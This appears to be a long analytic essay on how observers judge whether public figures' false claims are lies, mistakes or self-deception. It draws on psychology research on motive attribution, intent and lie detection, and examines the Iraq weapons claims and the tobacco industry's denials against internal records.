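In *The worst-motive fallacy*, Walmsley and O'Madagain (2020) gave 323 people one of four short stories about a character with a good and a bad motive for the same plan. In one, a politician wants to hire an unemployed engineer, partly to help him and partly so that he will trick her opponent's supporters into voting on the wrong day. When he refuses to send the misleading messages, she can either give him honest work or hire a hacker who will send them. Participants predicted the character's choice and rated each motive from −10 (very bad) to +10 (very good). They tended to expect the character to act on the motive they rated worse (p = 0.016).

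Walmsley and O'Madagain repeated the study at the journal editor's suggestion, with a plan registered in advance and eight new stories. The main result did not replicate when they analyzed all twelve stories together. It held among the 332 people who read the original four stories, but not among the 635 who read the new ones. They attribute this to the new stories, in which readers rated the good motives as more extreme than the bad ones, and conclude that the failure casts no doubt on the finding. That seems too generous, because they worked out the explanation after seeing the data and had excluded 41% of the responses, mostly because people failed attention checks or took the test twice.

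The original stories also make the suspicious answer look sensible. In one, Simon is going into town to buy his neighbour a present and to beat and rob a pensioner, but then has to choose between the two. A reader who expects him to choose the robbery is not obviously biased, because few people who would plan a robbery like that care mainly about the present.

In all twelve stories, however, readers expected the characters to behave worse than the readers said they would themselves. *The Worst-Motive Fallacy* (2023), a conference poster, similarly reports that 53 adolescent girls rated themselves as morally better than the characters in every scenario.

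### Opponents and their reasons

In the early studies of a series by Glenn Reeder and colleagues (2005), opponents of the Iraq war rated President George W. Bush's motives for going to war as more selfish than supporters did. The abstract, reprinted in the blog post *Are people who disagree with you inherently evil?*, reports a similar gap when people judged ordinary citizens' reasons for their views on the war, and on issues such as abortion and gay marriage. The gap was mostly confined to people who were highly involved in the issue. Another blog post, *None Evil or All Evil?*, quotes press coverage saying that both sides had the same bias, each thinking that its allies acted on principle and its opponents out of self-interest.

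These results show that the two sides disagree about Bush's motives, but not which side is wrong. His critics may have described them more accurately than his admirers did.

Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, got closer to measuring error because they asked both sides of a conflict about both sides. They wanted to know how far each group fights out of love for its own people and how far out of hatred for the other. American partisans answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and Israelis and Palestinians on a scale from 1 to 4:

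| Who answered | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 285 Democrats and Republicans | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| 497 Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| 1,266 Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

Among the American partisans and the Israelis, the gaps between love and hate were large by the usual standards of psychology. The smallest gap was in the Palestinians' ratings of themselves, where love barely exceeded hate. Israelis rated their own hatred at 2.30, while Palestinians rated it at 3.45. These figures can't both be right, but the Israelis may have understated their hatred as much as the Palestinians overstated it. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency to answer in a certain way, not a mistake.

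In one study, researchers offered some of 331 American partisans money for judging the other party accurately. Those who weren't offered money rated the other party's hate at 5.27 and its love at 3.89. Those who were offered it rated love higher than hate, at 4.70 and 4.35. People therefore seem able to set aside part of their hostility when they have a reason to. It is less clear that the payment made them better at judging motives, since the obvious way to earn it is to guess what the other party says about itself.

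Researchers have better evidence of error where they can check the answer. According to PsyPost's *People tend to exaggerate the immorality of their political opponents*, many Americans overestimate how willing the other side is to accept even basic moral wrongs. Learning that a single opponent condemned such wrongs made people more willing to engage with opponents and less inclined to dehumanise them. This mistake is about voters, though, and someone who makes it could still be right about their leader.

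### How harm makes an act look deliberate

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories about a company chairman who approves a profitable plan. In one story, the chairman learns that the plan will also harm the environment, says he doesn't care about that, and goes ahead. Of the people who read it, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. In the other, the plan will help the environment and the chairman cares just as little. Of the people who read that one, 77% said he did not help the environment intentionally.

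Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, repeated the experiment with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. In the harmful version, 90.5% called the side effect intentional, compared with 7.5% in the helpful version, a wider gap than in nearly all earlier studies. Philosophers still disagree about whether the gap reflects a mistake. Some think that "intentionally" is partly a moral word, and others that readers draw further conclusions about the chairman, such as that he must be callous.

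The effect extends beyond one word. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the field, notes that people are also more likely to say that the harmful chairman knew what would happen, decided to bring it about and was in favour of it. This matters when judging public claims, because "she knew" is supposed to be a finding of fact. Suppose two ministers give parliament the same wrong assurance about signalling, and a train then crashes on only one of their lines. The crash is not evidence of what either minister knew when she spoke, but people will probably find it easier to believe that the one whose line had the crash was lying.

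Observers also judge intent by what the speaker says about the harm. *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action* (Monroe, Reeder and James, 2015) describes a version in which a chief executive says either that he doesn't care about the environment or that harming it would be unfortunate. About 82% thought the uncaring executive harmed it intentionally, compared with only 40% for the regretful one. A politician's advisers can script expressions of regret, so observers who rely on them are easy to manipulate.

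Monroe and colleagues had 56 students read about a businessman who gives $10 million to a school for poor children, either by choice or because terrorists have threatened to kill him. The students rated whether his actions were intentional on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings for concrete actions such as writing the cheque averaged 6.2 when he was free and 4.8 when he was under threat. For broader descriptions such as helping the children, the averages were 5.7 and 2.4. Similarly, it is easy to agree that a politician read out a sentence on purpose, but whether she misled parliament on purpose depends on what was in her mind. An accuser who proves the narrow claim may persuade people of the broad one without giving any evidence for it.

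Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, proposed that people assume every action is intentional unless they stop to think. She asked people whether actions such as "She broke the vase" were deliberate or accidental. For actions that usually happen by accident, people given 2.4 seconds to answer chose "on purpose" 22% of the time, and those given 5 seconds did so 15% of the time. Eisenkoeck (2019), in *Judging the intentionality of ambiguous action*, repeated this online with 294 people and found 32% and 27%. But Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012), in *Intentional inferences are not more likely than unintentional ones*, did not find the difference for accidental-type actions, and their participants recognised unintentional actions faster than intentional ones. Eisenkoeck's other tests, which examined age, intelligence and memory load, did not support the theory.

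So hurrying has a small effect, and even hurried people called most such acts accidents. Eisenkoeck also describes an experiment by Moore and Pope in which the true cause was known. Viewers watched clips of a finger pressing a key and judged whether the person had pressed it or a hidden pulley had pulled the finger down. The pulley had pulled it every time, but viewers said "intentional" in 64% of cases.

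### Taking a script for a belief

Observers also err in the other direction, judging a speaker to be more sincere than she is. In *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and guess the writer's real opinion on a scale from 10 (against) to 70 (in favour). When the writer had chosen a side, the guesses averaged about 60 for the favourable essay and 17 for the hostile one. When an instructor had assigned the side, they still averaged 44 and 23. Readers allowed for the assignment, but much too little. Some gap may be justified, since people usually argue badly for a position they hate, but that seems too weak a reason for a difference of 21 points.

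Press secretaries, junior ministers and company spokesmen argue for positions that others assign them. If voters are like these students, they will overestimate how much such people believe what they say.

Psychologists often mention this result together with the actor-observer difference, the idea that people explain their own actions by circumstances and other people's by character. Walmsley and O'Madagain gave it as one reason to expect their fallacy. Bertram Malle tested the idea in *The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution* (2006), a meta-analysis of 173 published studies, and found an average difference of between −0.02 and 0.10 standard deviations, where researchers would call 0.2 small. The difference did appear when people explained bad events, and it reversed for good ones. A false public claim is a bad event, so the difference may well apply here, but as part of a habit of excusing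 oneself rather than a general rule about how people explain behaviour.

Malle's result came some 35 years after psychologists proposed the difference, which textbooks by then presented as fact. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) argues that the structure of social psychology pushes the field towards bleak findings about cruelty, conformity and bias. Someone who cites psychology to accuse everybody of being too suspicious may know only about the studies that found this.

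### Detecting lies

Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), combined experiments in which more than 24,000 people judged whether somebody was lying, with no special equipment or training. The participants were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies.

Judges thought a speaker was lying in 47 of every 100 cases where she was and in 39 of every 100 where she wasn't, so the impression that someone is lying has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. An observer who starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a minister is lying, and then watches her and feels sure of it, should raise that estimate to about 23%. Feeling sure that she is honest should lower it by a similarly small amount.

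Judges in these experiments believed more speakers than they doubted. The communication researcher Timothy Levine built his truth-default theory (2014) on this habit. He holds that people don't consider whether a statement is a lie unless something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive to lie, an inconsistency, a conflict with known facts or a warning. Levine thinks believing by default is a good policy, because most people lie rarely and a few people tell most of the lies. At Bond and DePaulo's rates, a judge would be right about 60% of the time if nine statements in ten were true, and 47% of the time if all were lies.

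The truth default operates before anybody knows that a claim is false, while people use Hanlon's razor to explain the claim after they learn it is false. Somebody can follow both, believing the minister's date in March and blaming a bad briefing when it proves wrong in June.

More recent experiments suggest that people can do much better with the right information. J. Pete Blair, Levine and Allison Shaw (2010) gave judges background on the situation a speaker was describing, and accuracy rose to about 75%. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues (2023), in *The Use-the-Best Heuristic Facilitates Deception Detection*, told people to judge a statement only by how detailed it was. Those who followed the rule distinguished lies from truths with 59% to 79% accuracy, while those who relied on intuition did no better than chance.

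Counting the details in a statement probably won't show whether a politician is lying. Most of the liars in these experiments were ordinary people making up a story by themselves, whereas a minister's staff can supply as much detail as she wants. Background knowledge should transfer better. A railway engineer who knows how long it takes to test signalling has a good chance of spotting an impossible date, however calmly the minister announces it.

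### How suspicious people miss lies

Somebody can think far too badly of his opponents and still fail to notice when they lie, because judging how often people lie and judging which of their statements are lies are separate skills. Suppose, with invented figures, that politicians on both sides make 100 claims each and 20 of those are lies. A partisan then decides which ones to disbelieve:

| | Claims he calls lies | Lies he catches | Honest claims he calls lies | Lies he misses |
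|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 50 | 11 | 39 | 9 |
| His own side | 15 | 4 | 11 | 16 |

A hostile partisan can think his opponents lie two and a half times as often as they do and still believe nearly half of their lies. A less hostile partisan would make fewer false accusations but would miss even more lies. The hostile partisan needs a better way to tell true claims from false ones, and disliking the speaker doesn't provide one. Reeder and Waytz asked about selfishness and hatred, but someone certain that the opposition leader despises the poor may still accept the leader's unemployment figure because he has no reason to check it.

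The most direct test with a politician supports the same conclusion. In *Truth Bias and Partisan Bias in Political Deception Detection* (2018), David Clementson showed about 600 American partisans a news interview with a politician labelled as a Democrat or a Republican. The politician either answered every question or dodged one. Most viewers trusted him whatever his label. Those who shared his party were good at recognising honest answers but bad at noticing the dodge, which opponents noticed more often. Opponents at least look for evasion, which is one reason to read the other side's press about one's own politicians.

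Suspicion can improve judgement when it is about something specific. In a 1990 experiment by Steven Fein, James Hilton and Dale Miller, students read an essay and judged the writer's real opinion. Readers who learned that the writer had been assigned his position still assumed he believed it, as in the Castro study. Readers who learned that he had chosen it freely, but might have wanted to please a professor with strong views, did not treat the essay as a guide to his opinion. Fein later described suspicion as actively weighing several plausible explanations of somebody's behaviour at once, which is close to the third view.

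Suspecting a public figure of a specific motive is very different from disliking them. A reader who suspects that a minister wants to protect a contractor has two explanations to compare and knows what documents to ask for, while a reader who just thinks she is a crook has stopped comparing explanations.

*The Sinister Attribution Error* (Kramer, 1994) reviews research in which people who felt under scrutiny overestimated how far other people's behaviour was aimed at them, and then distrusted those people's motives. Opposition politicians and campaigners are regularly under scrutiny, so they may see an attack when a department publishes awkward figures on the day of their conference, even if the statisticians were following a release calendar.

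### Governments seen from outside

The political scientist Robert Jervis described the same error between states in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), arguing that governments see one another as more centralised, planned and coordinated than they are. Officials know about the muddle in their own government because they work there, but they see only the results of another government's work and attribute them to a plan. If an ambassador is conciliatory in the same week that a general is aggressive, foreigners suspect a trick, though the two may not have spoken to each other.

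On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane flew into Soviet airspace after its pilot got lost while collecting air samples near the North Pole. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President John F. Kennedy the next day and asked whether the flight was a provocation. Given what he could see, it was reasonable for him to suspect that someone in Washington had chosen the moment.

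Jervis thought that the error could also make people too trusting. British leaders in the 1930s credited Hitler with a coherent purpose, but they supposed that it was limited and that concessions would satisfy it. Citizens can make the same mistake about their own leaders. A study summarized on History News Network looked at voters who believed that Saddam Hussein was linked to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Some believed this mainly because it made sense of the decision to invade Iraq. They assumed that the government had a good reason and worked out what it must have been.

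The same caution applies to a single department or company. When the transport department announces June and its website lists September, an observer who assumes one person is behind both will call it duplicity, though the web editor may just have old information. Observers may also judge organisations more harshly to begin with. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *The psychological reason we judge groups much more harshly than individuals*, reports research in which people saw themselves as moral, other individuals as decent and groups as falling short. If that carries over to public claims, people will accept "the department misled us" more readily than "she misled us" on the same evidence.

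### Words and clips that other people chose

Observers often read a public statement as if the speaker had picked every word. In "The minister has no current plans to delay", the word "current" seems chosen to leave room for a delay. But a lawyer may put "no current plans" into everything the department issues. Comparing the sentence with routine statements from the same office will show whether the wording is unusual. If it isn't, it is little evidence of the minister's motives.

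Drafting can also hide a deception. Suppose an official changes "the programme is on schedule" to "the programme is on its published schedule", knowing the published schedule is a week old. The minister reads the line out and believes it. Viewers who study her face will correctly decide she is sincere, but they will miss the official's intent to mislead them.

Clips can mislead observers because somebody chose where to cut. If a minister said "we're on schedule, provided the contractor's new figures hold", an opponent can stop the recording after three words and turn a careful forecast into an unqualified false claim. Her own office can cut out the part where she dodges a question. In Boris Johnson's interview about Porton Down, a short exchange that appears in only one of the published versions affects which question he seems to be answering.

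Slowing down a recording can mislead viewers, even if it is otherwise unedited. In *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent* (2016), Eugene Caruso, Zachary Burns and Benjamin Converse showed 1,610 people real footage of a murder or of violent contact in American football. Those who watched in slow motion thought the act more intentional, partly because they felt the person had more time to act. Showing people both speeds reduced the effect but did not remove it. The experiments tested physical acts, but a pause before an answer might well look more calculating in slow motion too.

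Knowing who supplied the material helps observers judge it. Fein, Allison McCloskey and Thomas Tomlinson (1997) exposed mock jurors to damaging pretrial publicity about a defendant. Telling the jurors to disregard it didn't work, but giving them a reason to suspect the motives behind it did. Similarly, a viewer who knows that a rival campaign edited a clip can judge it better than one who is told only that it may lack context.

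### One falsehood, several audiences

In January 2026 an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. President Trump said that she "violently, willfully, and viciously ran over the ICE Officer", and Vice-President JD Vance said that she had aimed her car at the agent and accelerated. In an article that month, the philosophers Jennifer Saul and Tim Kenyon say that she was turning her car to drive away, and that videos showing the claims to be clearly false were already circulating widely. They ask why anyone would lie when the evidence is so easy to find.

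Their answer is that a mass audience is several audiences. Some people never saw the videos, or saw them with commentary explaining that she was backing up to ram the agent, and they may believe the claim. Others know that it is false, and to them it displays the power of someone nobody can hold to account. Subordinates then have to repeat it, which proves their loyalty. Saul and Kenyon call such repetitions "compliance lies", and give the example of Sean Spicer defending false claims about the size of the crowd at Trump's 2017 inauguration. Still other people see two opposite accounts and give up on finding out what happened. News outlets that report what each side says add to the confusion, because they end up covering the quarrel instead of the shooting.

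Observers of public figures can easily make the mistake of assuming that a false claim was meant to convince them. When they see at once that a claim is false, they may think that no competent liar would have tried it, and conclude that the speaker is a fool or has made an error.

Saul and Kenyon mostly describe what blatant falsehoods can do, but an effect doesn't establish intent, as Scott Alexander argued about systems and their purposes. Their account of closed news feeds also weakens their conclusion. If millions of people could watch the video with a misleading commentary and sincerely see an attack, so could a president or a vice-president, who hears first from the agency whose officer fired. Observers also have to be careful with a theory that treats subtle falsehoods as deceit and blatant ones as shows of power, because under it no falsehood would count as a mistake.

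Better evidence would be something more likely to occur if the claim were a display of power than if it were a stubborn belief. Examples would be an official repeating the claim after a private briefing with the full footage, messages telling staff to use a particular phrase whatever the video showed, or a spokesman losing his job for declining to repeat the claim.

Since these pitfalls push in opposite directions, a general resolution to be more trusting or more suspicious will fix some of them and make the rest worse. It is more useful to know which one is likely in a given case and what to check:

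| Pitfall | Observer sees | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a government as one mind | Too much strategy | Who made each statement, and whether they knew of the other |
| Judging intent by the harm that followed | Too much strategy | What the speaker knew before the harm |
| Relying on an opponent's clip | Too much strategy | The whole recording at normal speed |
| Taking a script for the speaker's own belief | Too little strategy | Who wrote it, and whether she could have refused |
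| Looking only at the speaker's sincerity | Too little strategy | Earlier drafts, and who changed them |
| Assuming that a blatant falsehood was meant to convince everyone | Too little strategy | Who had to repeat it, and what happened to those who didn't |

### Testing observers on real speakers

Nobody knows whether, over a representative range of public falsehoods, observers see too much strategy or too little. The experiments on motives mostly use invented characters, who have no real motives to check observers' answers against. The experiments on lies mostly use people who have no staff or party and little at stake. Malle and Holbrook (2012) similarly complain that researchers studying how people explain behaviour write their examples to suit the inference they are studying, and that nobody knows how well the results apply to real life.

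A better experiment would use archives such as old cabinet papers and company records released in lawsuits, which often contain the briefings and private messages of people who made public claims at the time. Researchers could choose a set of these records by a fixed rule and take every false public claim in them, so that famous scandals were not overrepresented compared with dull mistakes. Two or three historians would read the private papers for each claim and decide whether the speaker was mistaken, had talked herself into believing it, didn't care whether it was true, or was lying. They would work separately, without knowing the speaker's party, and the researchers would drop cases on which the historians disagreed.

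Other people would then see only what the public could see when the speaker made the claim, and give a probability to each explanation. The claims should come from distant countries or decades, so that few participants would recognise them. The researchers could vary, one at a time, whether participants learn that the speaker belonged to a party like their own or to a rival one, whether they see the full speech or an opponent's extract, and whether they learn what harm followed.

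Two scores would matter. The first compares the average probability that participants gave to lying with the share of claims that were lies. If the historians found lies in 25% of cases and participants said 45% on average, participants see too much deceit. The second takes pairs of claims, one a lie and one an honest mistake, and counts how often participants gave the lie the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. An observer could do well on either score and badly on the other, like the partisan who was far too suspicious and still missed nine lies.

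With 200 claims, the estimated share of lies would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, but the archives wouldn't be a fair sample, which would add further error. Company records released in lawsuits would contain too many lies, because lawsuits happen where somebody already suspects fraud. Cabinet papers would contain too few, because careful deceivers don't write things down. Running the experiment separately on each kind of archive would at least show whether observers err in the same direction in both.

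## Three disputes checked against records and testimony

Nobody has run that experiment, but a few public disputes have brought out enough private records to test the four views on individual cases. US senators compared the Bush administration's speeches about Iraq with the secret intelligence of the time, and a federal judge reviewed decades of cigarette companies' internal files. The dispute over Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, has so far produced much testimony but fewer documents.

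### Iraq's weapons

In the months before the March 2003 invasion of Iraq, President George W. Bush and his senior officials told Americans that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons, was trying to build a nuclear bomb and had ties to al-Qaeda. After the invasion, investigators searched Iraq and found no stockpiles. Opponents said Bush had lied, while the administration blamed faulty intelligence. Few people outside the government could judge between these accounts, because the intelligence was secret.

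The Senate Intelligence Committee looked at the spy agencies first. Its July 2004 report centred on the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint assessment of the kind that is supposed to be the agencies' most authoritative. In it, the agencies wrote that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The senators found that these judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting", according to Kerr's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (2004). They also found that the agencies had not properly explained their doubts to policymakers, according to excerpts in OnTheIssues' *the Senate Intelligence Committee unanimous report on Iraq* (2004). Both findings help the officials, since someone who receives a confident but badly founded assessment can repeat it in good faith.

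The committee took four more years to publish *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008), which compares the officials' words with what the agencies had told them. According to Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, staff checked five major speeches by Bush, Vice-President Dick Cheney and Secretary of State Colin Powell, along with other statements from the summer of 2002 onwards, against hundreds of intelligence documents written before 19 March 2003. They ignored what investigators learned after the war, so a claim could be wrong and still count as substantiated.

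The committee's Democratic chairman, Rockefeller (2008), used a speech to the Senate, *Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, to list six of the unsupported claims. *Did We Get Lied Into War?* (Behreandt, 2008) quotes many of the conclusions.

| What officials claimed | What the committee found |
|---|---|
| Iraq had biological weapons and mobile laboratories | The intelligence supported this |
| Iraq had chemical weapons | The intelligence supported this |
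| Iraq was making chemical weapons (claims before October 2002) | Officials left out the agencies' uncertainty |
| Iraq had an active nuclear weapons programme | The intelligence generally supported this, but officials left out substantial disagreement |
| Iraq had contacts with al-Qaeda | The intelligence supported this, but officials gave the impression that the contacts had led to real cooperation |
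| Iraq had weapons sites buried too deep to bomb | The intelligence did not support this |
| Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners, or Iraq had given al-Qaeda weapons training | The intelligence did not support this |
| Saddam was prepared to give terrorists weapons of mass destruction to attack the United States | The intelligence contradicted this |
| Descriptions of Iraq after an invasion | Officials left out the agencies' concerns and uncertainties |

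The nuclear claims are the clearest case of public statements leaving out disagreement within the government. On 8 September 2002 Cheney said the government knew "with absolute certainty" that Saddam was buying equipment to enrich uranium. The same day the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, said that aluminium tubes bound for Iraq were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". But the State Department's intelligence bureau did not think Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and the Department of Energy thought the tubes were probably for something else. The Senate Democratic Caucus' *Senate Intelligence Committee Report Confirms Bush Administration Spun the Truth* (2008), a partisan document, presents Cheney's and Rice's remarks alongside the committee's text.

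Cheney may have been certain about Iraq, but his government was not. An official who says "we know" makes a claim about the state of the evidence as well as about Iraq. He could easily be honestly wrong about Iraq, because he relies on others for that information. He has much less excuse for being wrong about the evidence, since he sees the assessments himself.

Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld made a similar leap in 2002, when he told a House committee that air strikes could not reach every weapons site the government knew of and that many were deep underground. Many analysts did suspect that such sites existed, Senator Ron Wyden told the Los Angeles Times (*Senate war report rebukes Bush, Cheney*), but no agency claimed to know where they were or was certain that there were any.

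The officials' claims about al-Qaeda departed further from what they had been hearing. The CIA had repeatedly dismissed the idea that Iraq and al-Qaeda were cooperating partners. In October 2002 the intelligence agencies judged that Saddam was then unwilling to use terrorism against the United States, partly because he feared strengthening its case for war. Gertz (2008) quotes the passage in *CNN, Fox News falsely suggested Senate report finding Bush administration “misled Americans”*, including a qualification in the officials' favour. The agencies found Saddam's intentions hard to gauge, and most thought he would be more likely to start hostilities if he believed an invasion was coming.

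Cheney's remarks about Mohamed Atta, who led the hijackers of 11 September, were more careful than they sounded. He said in September 2002 that he was not alleging Iraqi responsibility for the attacks, then added that "we have reporting that places him in Prague" with an Iraqi intelligence officer. Such reporting existed, and listeners would naturally conclude that the government believed it, but the agencies never confirmed the meeting.

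### The dissent, and a quotation cut short

Four of the committee's seven Republicans, led by Christopher Bond, signed a dissent. They objected that the Democrats had refused to examine statements by the Clinton administration, had distorted what Bush's officials said and had not let those officials reply. They also collected Democrats' own warnings about Iraq, including Rockefeller's statement in October 2002 that Iraq was "an imminent threat". The committee adopted the report by 10 votes to 5, with two Republicans, Chuck Hagel and Olympia Snowe, in favour. But both said they would probably have backed some of the amendments that the committee never voted on.

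The officials should have had a chance to answer, because they might have identified a briefing or a source that the staff had missed. Rockefeller, a Democrat, had little reason to help Bush sell a war, so his alarm is some evidence that an informed person could sincerely believe the weapons existed. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because he relied on the same agencies, and he later said that senators had received the October estimate only three days before they were due to vote. It also doesn't support the claims about a partnership with al-Qaeda, which the agencies rejected.

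Hiatt argued in his *Washington Post* column *Report complicates 'Bush Lied' mantra* that the committee had largely cleared Bush, quoting its finding that his nuclear statements "were generally substantiated by intelligence community estimates". The blog post *Beyond "Bush Lied"* (2008) pointed out that the committee added in the same sentence that the statements did not convey the substantial disagreements in the intelligence community. Hiatt's quotation was accurate but gave readers a false idea of the finding, much the same fault the committee had found in the speeches. He conceded elsewhere in the column that the administration, and Cheney in particular, had at times spoken with too much certainty.

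In 2004, House Democrats logged statements about Iraq that Bush and four senior officials had made in 125 speeches, interviews and other appearances. They thought most of the statements were misleading because they conveyed false certainty or left out doubts. Although they were Bush's political opponents, they classed only ten as simply false, according to the Congressional Record (2004).

### Four readings of the Iraq claims

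Hanlon's razor, which favors error over malice as an explanation, would have worked well in 2003 for the claims about Iraq's weapons stockpiles, because senators found that officials had been wrongly briefed. A wrong briefing can't explain the claim that Iraq was al-Qaeda's partner, because the briefers had said the opposite. That claim might still have been careless, but officials repeated it for months while the people who doubted it worked for them.

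The omissions reveal little about whether officials believed what they were saying. Davis's approach would give weight to the fact that all the doubts they left out would have weakened the case for war, especially since the committee chose the speeches for their importance rather than to find one-sided errors. But the speeches argued for war, and advocates for anything leave out more from the other side. The pattern confirms that officials wanted to persuade people, which they never denied.

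Comparing officials who had the same information helps separate belief from deceit. Bob Woodward, in a passage the Senate Democrats quote, reports that Powell did not believe in the Prague meeting and refused to include it in his February 2003 speech to the United Nations. So the material was weak enough for a colleague to reject. Powell was not always cautious, though, since the committee criticised both him and Bush for suggesting a partnership.

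The committee also found that few intelligence papers about post-war Iraq existed before January 2003 and that senior policymakers had not asked for any. Like the transport minister's unopened report, this suggests self-deception more than lying. The evidence isn't conclusive, because officials had other sources that the committee did not examine, and the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had already warned that American troops would meet serious resistance.

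Scott McClellan, Bush's press secretary from 2003 to 2006, gives some support to this reading in his memoir. He wrote that he did not believe Bush or his White House "deliberately or consciously sought to deceive the American people". He also described overhearing Bush tell a supporter that he honestly couldn't remember whether he had tried cocaine, and feeling that Bush was convincing himself of something convenient. McClellan's account may be biased in either direction, since he liked Bush but was also making a damaging accusation against a former employer. The cocaine story has no direct bearing on Iraq, but it is one of the few firsthand accounts of how Bush formed beliefs in private.

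The best explanation therefore differs from claim to claim, and both "Bush lied" and "Bush was misled" are too broad. Bad information accounts well for the claims about stockpiles. For the claims of a partnership with al-Qaeda, motivated belief and indifference to the truth look more probable than an honest mistake, and deceit remains possible.

The historian Prados (2008), in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, thinks that even the word "substantiated" is too generous to the administration, because officials had pressed the agencies for the answers they wanted. Cheney went to CIA headquarters almost a dozen times. Officials presented the CIA's public paper on Iraq as a summary of the October estimate, but a draft of the paper existed in July, before anyone had requested the estimate, and later changes only strengthened the charges. Suppose that the agencies would back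 a claim in 90 of 100 cases where officials were sincerely relying on them, and that independent agencies would back a claim officials had settled on beforehand in only 30 of 100 cases. The agencies' agreement is then three times as probable if the officials were sincere. If the agencies give in to pressure and back the claim in 75 of those cases instead of 30, the ratio drops to 1.2, and their agreement is hardly evidence of sincerity.

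How far political pressure distorted the intelligence is disputed. The Senate's 2004 investigators and a presidential commission both found no political distortion, though Prados thinks their reports cite incidents that suggest otherwise. Some of his own evidence points against distortion. The CIA sent a retired ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to check a report that Iraq was buying uranium in Niger, and he found nothing to support it. Nobody gave Cheney the result, although he had asked about the matter twice.

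The fourth view comes closest to what the committee did. Rockefeller told the Senate that where the intelligence did not support a statement, "the committee renders no judgment as to why". The committee did express concern that a president can declassify intelligence that suits him and keep the rest secret. That problem needs fixing whether a president is lying or has fooled himself. Outside the report, Rockefeller was less restrained and accused the administration of leading the country into war "under false pretenses".

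### What the cigarette companies knew

The evidence of deceit is much stronger against the cigarette industry. In 1999 the US government sued the main manufacturers under RICO, a racketeering statute. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that they had, as Judge David Sentelle later put it, "for decades conspired to deny the health effects of smoking". The government alleged fraud, which requires a specific intent to defraud, so Kessler had to decide what the companies knew as well as whether they were wrong.

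The companies' explanation was that they had sincerely doubted the science. These are some of the statements and internal papers in the case:

| Company | In public | In private |
|---|---|---|
| R.J. Reynolds | 1954: signs a newspaper advertisement stating that there is "no proof" smoking causes lung cancer | 1953: one of its chemists surveys the research and concludes that clinical studies tend to confirm a link with heavy smoking |
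| Philip Morris | 1971: its chairman says on television that he does not believe cigarettes are hazardous | 1961: its research director reports cancer-causing substances in nearly every class of compound in smoke |
| Brown & Williamson | 1994: its chief executive tells Congress that he believes nicotine is not addictive | 1963: its general counsel writes that nicotine is addictive |
| Philip Morris | 1970s: sells Marlboro Lights as a cigarette with less tar | 1975: its researchers find that smokers take larger puffs on Lights and get no less smoke |

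In 1954 it was reasonable to presume error. The studies linking smoking and cancer were only a few years old, and "no proof" was defensible, even if a Reynolds chemist was already worried. Presuming error became much less reasonable with each decade. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product", because doubt was the best way to compete with the facts in the public's mind. Observers who favour the second view usually have to infer an aim from its effects, but here an executive had written the aim down.

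The claim about Marlboro Lights was a palter. Testing machines did measure less tar, because they take the same puff every time. Smokers vary their puffs, and those who switched to Lights to protect their lungs gained little or nothing. The companies later argued to the Supreme Court that words such as "light" were true on at least one reasonable reading. They were correct, but any palterer can make that defence. The company's 1975 study matters because its researchers knew by then that the reading most smokers relied on was false.

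The fourth view would have led a regulator to act long before anyone saw these papers. Congress did so in 1965, when it required a health warning on every packet without deciding whether the manufacturers believed their denials. But the manufacturers continued their denials after the warnings appeared, and only the later lawsuit revealed what they had known.

### How a company can intend something

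A company has no mind of its own, and the person who knows the truth is often not the one who speaks. The lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote his note 31 years before the company's chief executive testified. The executive might never have read it, and a scientist who knew about nicotine might not have known what the press office was saying. Combining what one person knew with what another said could make the company seem dishonest even if both people were honest.

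Kessler thought she could infer a company's intent from all the circumstances, including what its employees collectively knew. The manufacturers objected that there was no finding that any individual connected with them had said something he believed to be false. Philip Morris's parent company, Altria, made the same objection on its own behalf, telling the Supreme Court that the lower courts had inferred its intent from other companies' acts, with no finding about any particular person (Altria, 2010).

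The D.C. Circuit upheld the verdict against the manufacturers in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009). It was wary of the theory of collective intent. In an earlier case, the same court had allowed employees' knowledge to be pooled but looked for wrongful intent in particular employees. The judges found they did not need the theory, because the evidence let Kessler infer that the senior people responsible for the denials knew they were false. They sent four points about the remedy back to her and removed two defunct industry bodies from the order, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States, et al. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2009). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010, which left the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

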